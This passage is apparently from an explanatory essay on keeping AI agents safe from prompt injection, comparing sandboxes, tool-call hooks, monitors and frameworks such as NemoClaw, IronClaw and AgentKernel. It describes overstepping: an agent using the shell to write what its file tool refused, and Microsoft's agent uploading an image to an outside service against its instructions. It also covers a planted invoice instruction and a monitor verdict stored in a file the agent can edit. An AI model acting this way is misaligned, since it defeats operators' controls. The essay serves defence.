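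Dividing a job among agents can also reduce risk. A worker with access to one file can do less damage than a single agent with access to everything. The low infection rates for errors that began with workers also suggest that a coordinator can contain a mistake. This advantage disappears if workers inherit all the coordinator's permissions or if the coordinator repeats whatever they report.

The most appealing argument for adding agents is that they can check each other, but the evidence for this is mixed. Shapira and colleagues observed one agent, Doug, warn another, Mira, that a researcher's request looked like an attempt to probe their file systems. Mira had already complied but said it would refuse such requests in future. The researchers found no lasting record of this rule in Mira's memory, so the warning may have had no effect beyond the conversation.

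In another exchange, the same two agents correctly rejected an email from someone who claimed to be their real owner and said an impostor had taken over the owner's Discord account. They confirmed their decision by asking that Discord account. If the email had been true, they would have been asking the impostor. Because both agents relied on the same account, their agreement did not amount to two independent checks.

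A reviewer that misses 20% of errors when its mistakes are independent of the first agent's may miss all of them when both agents rely on the same false note. This may help explain why reviewers did not reliably stop the planted notice in the experiments by Xie and colleagues. Their defence breaks messages into claims, compares these with confirmed ones and can check uncertain claims against outside evidence. It prevented the error from reaching the final result in at least 89% of runs. A reviewer is most useful when it has a source that the first agent can't influence.

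### A second agent for the invoices

Suppose the invoice agent, still in its narrow container, starts a separate sub-agent to read each PDF and then enters the total itself. The effect depends largely on which permissions the reader gets:

| | Reader with inherited permissions | Reader with only what it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Files it can read | 1,201 | 1 |
| Secrets it can use | 2 | 1, for the model's provider |
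| Access to the accounts | Everything the key allows | None |
| What it can return | Any text | A supplier, an invoice number and an amount |

The second agent makes security worse if it inherits the main agent's permissions. A sentence in a PDF could then lead a reader agent to use the accounting key directly, and 40 reader agents would hold that key each morning in addition to the main agent.

Splitting the work among agents with narrow permissions makes it safer than giving it all to one agent. If a single agent processes 40 invoices and the first contains a planted instruction, that text stays in its context while it enters the other 39. Even if the accounting tool limits each draft to €5,000, the instruction could affect all 40 drafts, worth up to €200,000. If each invoice instead goes to a separate agent that reads it and then stops, the same instruction could falsify only one draft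 of up to €5,000.

The protection depends on code that checks the three returned values before the main agent sees them. If the reader could return any text as the supplier's name, it could pass on the planted instruction, so the code should accept only names from the company's list of suppliers.

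## Moving the checks outside the agent's process

The check on the reader's three values is reliable because it is ordinary code, which the text of an invoice can't alter. A sentence in the agent's instructions, such as "accept only suppliers on our list", would be quicker to write and wouldn't need a programmer, but the invoice's text could influence whether the model applies it.

### Three places for a rule

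Suppose the employee wants to keep the agent out of the payroll folder. The rule can go in the model's input, in a check on tool calls or in a sandbox on the host computer.

The rule is in the model's input, as a sentence in the system prompt. The model will usually follow it, and may even apply it sensibly to a payroll file that someone saved in the wrong folder. But the suppliers' invoices are in the same context, and no other part of the system enforces the rule.

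A check on tool calls is code that runs between the model's request and the tool. It can inspect the tool's name and arguments, so it can refuse a path in the payroll folder or an amount over €5,000. It usually can't follow what a script does once the script is running.

A host sandbox limits the whole process. If the operator has not mounted the payroll folder, the agent can't open it with the file tool, the shell or a script. But a sandbox only controls access to files and connections, so it can allow traffic to the accounting service but can't check whether a total is correct.

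Users can easily confuse these controls. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code describes one approval step as "a permission gate, not a sandbox" and refers users to the file system controls if they want to limit what the agent can write.

### An audit of eleven defences

Li and colleagues argue that a rule in the prompt can't be a reference monitor, "however carefully the rule is worded or the model is trained". Such a rule fails all three of Anderson's criteria, which they also applied to other defences:

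| Defence | How it works | Impossible to bypass | Tamper-proof | Verifiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System-prompt rules | Text tells the model what to do | No | No | No |
| Spotlighting | Markers set outside text apart | No | No | No |
| Instruction hierarchy | Training teaches the model which instructions take priority | Partly | No | No |
| StruQ and SecAlign | Training teaches the model to separate instructions from data | Partly | No | No |
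| Hooks | Code intercepts each tool call | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Information-flow control | Code limits where data from each source may go | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Capability gating | Code limits which tools the agent may call | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Proactive monitoring | A monitor tries to act before a violation | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Constraint language | Code enforces rules written in a small formal language | Yes | Yes | Yes |
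| Formal policy enforcement | Code enforces a formally stated policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Host sandbox | The host limits the whole process | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The marks are judgements about design, and the researchers did not measure how often attacks get past each defence. The "yes" marks also hold only if every relevant action passes through the check. That condition failed in the researchers' own file experiment, where the agent used the shell to write what its file tool had refused.

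Host sandboxes get full marks because Li and colleagues use "verifiable" narrowly, to mean that someone can check the policy in advance. A list of three permitted folders meets that standard, although the kernel that enforces the list is far too large to meet Anderson's. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) points out that nobody has formally verified the usual production sandboxes, and cites Copy Fail, a Linux kernel flaw that let programs gain privileges and went undiscovered for almost ten years.

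Some products put a second model outside the agent to judge its actions. Li and colleagues tested the monitors in Claude Code and Codex CLI by giving each one five kinds of failed reply, such as an empty answer or a dropped connection. Both monitors blocked the action in every case, after one to three minutes of retries. With a working model, Codex CLI's monitor approved all 30 harmless actions, and Claude Code's approved 14 of 15. It classed the remaining action, on a test file, as "irreversible local destruction" and sent the agent a message saying it could try another tool.

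Both monitors therefore failed safely. But each reads text that the agent wrote, and Codex CLI keeps its monitor's verdict in a file that the agent can change. The experiment did not test whether a monitor would approve a harmful action, so it is evidence that the monitors handle breakdowns safely, but not that they can resist an attacker.

### A wrapper around an existing agent

Researchers were separating the parts of agents before the current products appeared. AIOS gave agents a scheduler, managed storage and an interface modelled on an operating system's. According to Zou and colleagues, who propose a rival system, agents hosted on the AIOS server share the server's memory and can bypass that interface. IsolateGPT focused on isolating apps from one another as they run, while CaMeL used an interpreter to control the flow of information.

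NemoClaw leaves the agent largely as it is and puts a boundary around it. The appeal of this approach, as Pirch and colleagues explain, is that adding security to an existing agent is difficult and error-prone, while users want to keep its features. NVIDIA's *NemoClaw Architecture Overview* describes four layers of protection:

- The network layer blocks connections to unapproved destinations.
- The file system layer makes system folders read-only and leaves two areas writable.
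- The process layer blocks attempts to gain privileges and dangerous requests to the kernel.
- The inference layer sends the agent's model requests through controlled routes.

NemoClaw fixes the file and process rules when it creates the sandbox, but an operator can change the network and inference rules while the agent runs. If the agent tries to reach a new address, NemoClaw blocks the request and asks the operator, whose approval lasts for the life of that sandbox. This is convenient, but a tired operator can gradually approve a long list of addresses.

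The sandbox holds placeholders for most credentials, and a gateway outside it inserts the real credentials into approved requests. NVIDIA lists an exception for some messaging services, such as WhatsApp accounts paired by QR code, whose session credentials stay in the sandbox.

NemoClaw also adds text to the prompt telling the agent to try permitted actions first and then report whether a policy or a technical fault stopped it. This is a sensible use of a prompt rule because NemoClaw doesn't rely on it for enforcement, so an agent that ignores it still can't open the blocked connection.

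Inside the boundary, OpenClaw's users, skills and memory still share one agent, and the wrapper can't separate them.

### A rebuilt framework with restricted tools

IronClaw is a new framework written in Rust, a programming language that prevents many memory errors. This protects the code that handles untrusted files and messages, but Pirch and colleagues note that memory safety does nothing against prompt injection or a badly chosen permission.

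IronClaw's more important change is to confine individual tools. According to a third-party copy of its documentation, each tool must declare which secrets it may use, and the host adds them to outgoing requests so that the tool never receives them. If the invoice agent had one tool for the accounting service and another for currency rates, a flaw in the currency tool would not expose the accounting key.

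Such boundaries stop one tool from taking another's key, but both tools' results still go into the same context. The currency tool could return a false instruction that leads the model to misuse the accounting tool.

### An operating system for agents

Zou and colleagues propose AgentKernel, a system that would put a separate security program between the agent and everything it uses. The agent would connect to the model, tools and storage through one adapter each, and the security program would control all three adapters. The program would also hold the agent's private key, so the agent could not prove its identity or delegate work without the program.

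When an agent processes an invoice, the security program would label the text as coming from outside and filter it before the model reads it. If the agent saved a note, the program would label the note according to its sources. Before a tool runs, the program would work out which files and addresses the tool may use and have the Linux kernel enforce that list on the tool and every process it starts. Afterwards, the program would compare what happened with the agent's stated plan.

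Several people can set an agent's permissions, and AgentKernel would allow only what all of them permit:

*S*(effective) = *S*(developer) ∩ *S*(operator) ∩ *S*(context)

Suppose the developer permits an agent to read invoices, enter drafts and send email. The company operating it permits reading invoices, entering drafts and, by mistake, changing bank details. If the current task permits only reading invoices and entering drafts, the agent can do only those two things. Even if the task's settings also mistakenly permitted changing bank details, the agent couldn't do so, because the developer didn't permit it.

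AgentKernel would give each note in memory its own trust label. If it labeled whole sessions instead, one untrusted web page would make the employee's own preferences from that session untrusted too. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could obscure where a note came from and get it a more trusted label than it deserves.

Zou and colleagues have not yet reported thorough tests of AgentKernel's security or speed. They also acknowledge that its trusted part is large and includes two components based on language models. That is hard to reconcile with Anderson's requirement that the mechanism be small enough to analyse. The kernel enforcement depends on a Linux facility with limited support on macOS and Windows. The design fails if the agent keeps any other route to its tools, such as an old key in a settings file.

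### A proof about the framework's own code

Moon and Varshney tried to prove a property of the framework's code so that no one would need to take the code on trust. They chose PocketFlow, a minimal framework that represents an agent's work as a graph of steps. The model can request four types of action. The safety policy lets the model read files only in its workspace, lets it call only approved tools, and limits the number of steps.

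The proof assumes nothing about the model's behaviour. Wherever the program would ask the model for an action, the proof checker assumes that any action of the permitted types could come back. The policy Π then has to hold for every possible step:

Π(*s*, *a*, *e*, *s*′)

Here *s* is the state before the step, *a* the requested action, *e* the resulting outside effect and *s*′ the state afterwards. A refused request counts as a step with no outside effect.

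Moon and Varshney first describe a simple abstract machine and prove that it obeys the policy for every sequence of actions. They then prove that a more detailed model of the framework starts in a matching state, and that each of its steps matches a permitted step of the simple machine. By induction, every run of the detailed model obeys the policy. They wrote the proof in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. Dafny also translates the verified program into Python.

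AI models wrote much of the specification and proof. In four runs on two workflows, they used 1.6 to 3.4 million tokens per run, and Dafny checked each path in at most 2.5 seconds. The resulting Python program rejected every forbidden action in a set of behavioural tests.

A valid proof can still prove the wrong property. In one setting, the AI could see the framework's code while writing the safety property, and it left a field empty because the template did not fit the workflow. The rule about that field was then trivially true because it had nothing to apply to. The specification still passed all three of the researchers' quality checks, and they propose another check for such empty rules.

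The guarantee also covers only effects that pass through the permitted actions. If a developer adds an action that runs any shell command, the proof establishes almost nothing useful about the files that command can reach. If the invoice agent's action type allowed only reading today's invoices and entering drafts, a much stronger proof would be possible, but the agent could still enter a draft with the wrong amount.

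The four approaches differ in maturity as well as in what they protect:

| Approach | What it enforces | What it leaves open | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| NemoClaw | Limits around the whole agent | Leaks between users, skills and memories inside it | Working software; Pirch and colleagues attacked it |
| IronClaw | Limits on individual sandboxed tools | Leaks between users, and tools outside the sandbox | Working software; Pirch and colleagues attacked it |
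| AgentKernel | Checks on model input, memory and tools | Other routes to the same resources, and classifier errors | A proposal with an argument for its security |
| Verified PocketFlow | A fixed policy for every permitted type of action | Effects outside those actions, and harmful permitted actions | A computer-checked proof and behavioural tests on a small framework |

### How Microsoft rebuilt its agent

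Azure SRE Agent originally ran its reasoning, generated code, tools and credentials on one machine. After the agent replaced its expired GitHub credential and caused other incidents during development, Microsoft's engineers moved enforcement outside the agent's process in four stages. Most stages revealed a problem that the next one addressed.

The first step was to move tools and generated code into a small virtual machine for each agent, while the reasoning loop stayed in a separate, trusted program. One reason was that an agent had uploaded a test image to an outside service. It had received an alert with a screenshot and had no tool for reading images, so it used a free text-recognition service it found on the internet. Its instructions prohibited the upload, but no network rule blocked it. The virtual machine blocks outgoing connections by default, so the same upload would fail.

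The agent can still install software and start programs inside its virtual machine, but it can no longer read or change the code that assigns its tools, applies policy or obtains credentials. The tools still need to log in to services, though, and any credentials stored in the virtual machine would be available to every program there.

The engineers therefore gave each tool a handle, a meaningless value that only a proxy outside the agent's process can exchange for a credential. A handle works once, for one tool call, one destination and one operation. If the agent asks to push code to one branch of a project, the handle can't give it access to another project.

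According to Microsoft's product documentation, however, a separate identity service issues a short-lived token to each tool process, and one type of token lasts about an hour. The documentation calls credential theft "structurally impossible", but code that holds a working token could misuse it before it expires. The two accounts may describe different versions, but the design with handles is stronger.

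Even handles don't protect secrets that appear in ordinary data. During an investigation, the agent found a customer's password or key in a code repository, quoted it in its report and saved it to memory with a note never to use it. The note was meant as a precaution, but saving it with the secret created another copy. The team is testing software that removes secrets from tool results before the model reads them.

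The third boundary covers actions that use valid credentials in the wrong circumstances, such as shutting down a virtual machine after only three of five safety checks. The team is building a separate guard that scores each proposed action by its type, target and supporting evidence. Low-risk actions would proceed, while an action with missing evidence would wait for a person. The engineers describe this as the least settled part of their design.

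Finally, the new design had to account for people sharing the agent. Someone with few permissions could save a false instruction in shared memory and wait for an administrator's session to act on it. The design therefore sets up the agent's tools, visible memory and credentials according to the person making the request. The agent may have less authority than that person, but never more. This applies Hardy's solution to the confused deputy problem, since the agent no longer has extra authority that someone else could use.

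The team says the agent can now do a wider range of work without supervision. An incident or failed deployment can start an investigation with nobody in the chat, and the agent stops when it needs a person's authority. This is plausible, but Microsoft gives no figures for time saved, incidents avoided or legitimate work blocked. The team also kept finding gaps, including one that let the agent carry out a blocked action through another channel that skipped the hooks.

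### What a sandbox can't judge

Supporters of application-level checks object that a sandbox doesn't check whether an action suits the task. *AgentWall* (Aravind, 2026) notes that a shell can run in a container and still execute the wrong command. Eran Sandler, whose company develops a tool for controlling agents' actions, said at an event reported by O'Reilly that isolation keeps things contained but doesn't make judgment calls.

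AgentWall intercepts tool calls and allows them, refuses them or asks the user. It made the expected decision in 13 of 14 test calls, with an average delay of about 0.2 milliseconds. In the other case, it refused a call to delete a temporary folder instead of asking the user, because a rule meant to protect the whole disk was too broad. That error is safe, but 14 calls tested by the tool's own developer are weak evidence that AgentWall would catch most harmful actions.

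The objection is correct about sandboxes, but other checks can evaluate individual actions from outside the agent's process. Khan's SoundGate does this, and Microsoft's planned guard would too.

Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit runs in the agent's process by design, which makes it easy to add to existing agents in several programming languages. Developers can also adopt its parts separately. Zou and colleagues argue that compromised code in the same process could change the policy or call a tool directly. They suggest running the toolkit on top of AgentKernel, so that developers keep the toolkit's detailed policies and AgentKernel adds enforcement beneath it.

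Microsoft already offers a similar combination. InfoQ (2026) reports that the toolkit can check code and tool names before anything runs in an Azure sandbox, while a proxy at the sandbox's edge blocks connections to unapproved destinations, even if the policy in the agent's process would allow them. Operating systems are also gaining such boundaries. Microsoft (2026) announced process isolation for agents on Windows, which GitHub's command-line coding agent has adopted.

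As with SoundGate, an outside check protects only the routes that pass through it. Blocking every other route at the network boundary stops the agent from bypassing the check, but it may break something the employee needs.

Even a boundary that works perfectly can keep an agent from finishing its task. In Microsoft's case, blocking the text-recognition service prevented a leak, but the agent still could not read the screenshot. The team would have to supply an approved tool or leave that part of the investigation to a person. Zou and colleagues argue that strong boundaries ultimately make agents more useful, because operators can safely grant wider permissions. Microsoft's experience partly supports this, but nobody has measured the overall effect.

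### Making the model harder to mislead

Better models remain important even when checks run outside the agent's process. For example, a planted instruction could tell the invoice agent to enter €4,900 instead of €490 for a known supplier. The tool, destination, supplier and amount would all satisfy the rules, so only the model's judgement could prevent the error before someone reviews the draft.

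There is less evidence on how much a better model helps. When Pirch and colleagues repeated their attacks on IronClaw with Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5.5, the models carried out most of them without objection, though some attacks needed adapted prompts and one failed with GPT-5.5. The researchers attribute this to the identity the framework gives the agent, which encourages the model to be helpful and to assume its surroundings are safe. But their attacks target weaknesses in the agents' software, so the results don't measure the effect of training against prompt injection. Pirch and colleagues treat the model as untrusted but accept defences against injection as a useful addition.

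Better resistance and outside limits reduce different parts of the expected loss:

expected loss = *P*(attack succeeds) × loss if it succeeds

Suppose a planted instruction succeeds 10% of the time and can then falsify drafts worth €200,000. The expected loss is €20,000 per attempt. A model that cuts the success rate to 2% reduces the expected loss to €4,000. Giving each invoice to a separate, narrow reader limits the loss to one €5,000 draft, so the expected loss is €500 with the original model and €100 with the better one.

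An attacker who keeps trying may eventually mislead even the better model, but the €5,000 limit still applies to each draft.
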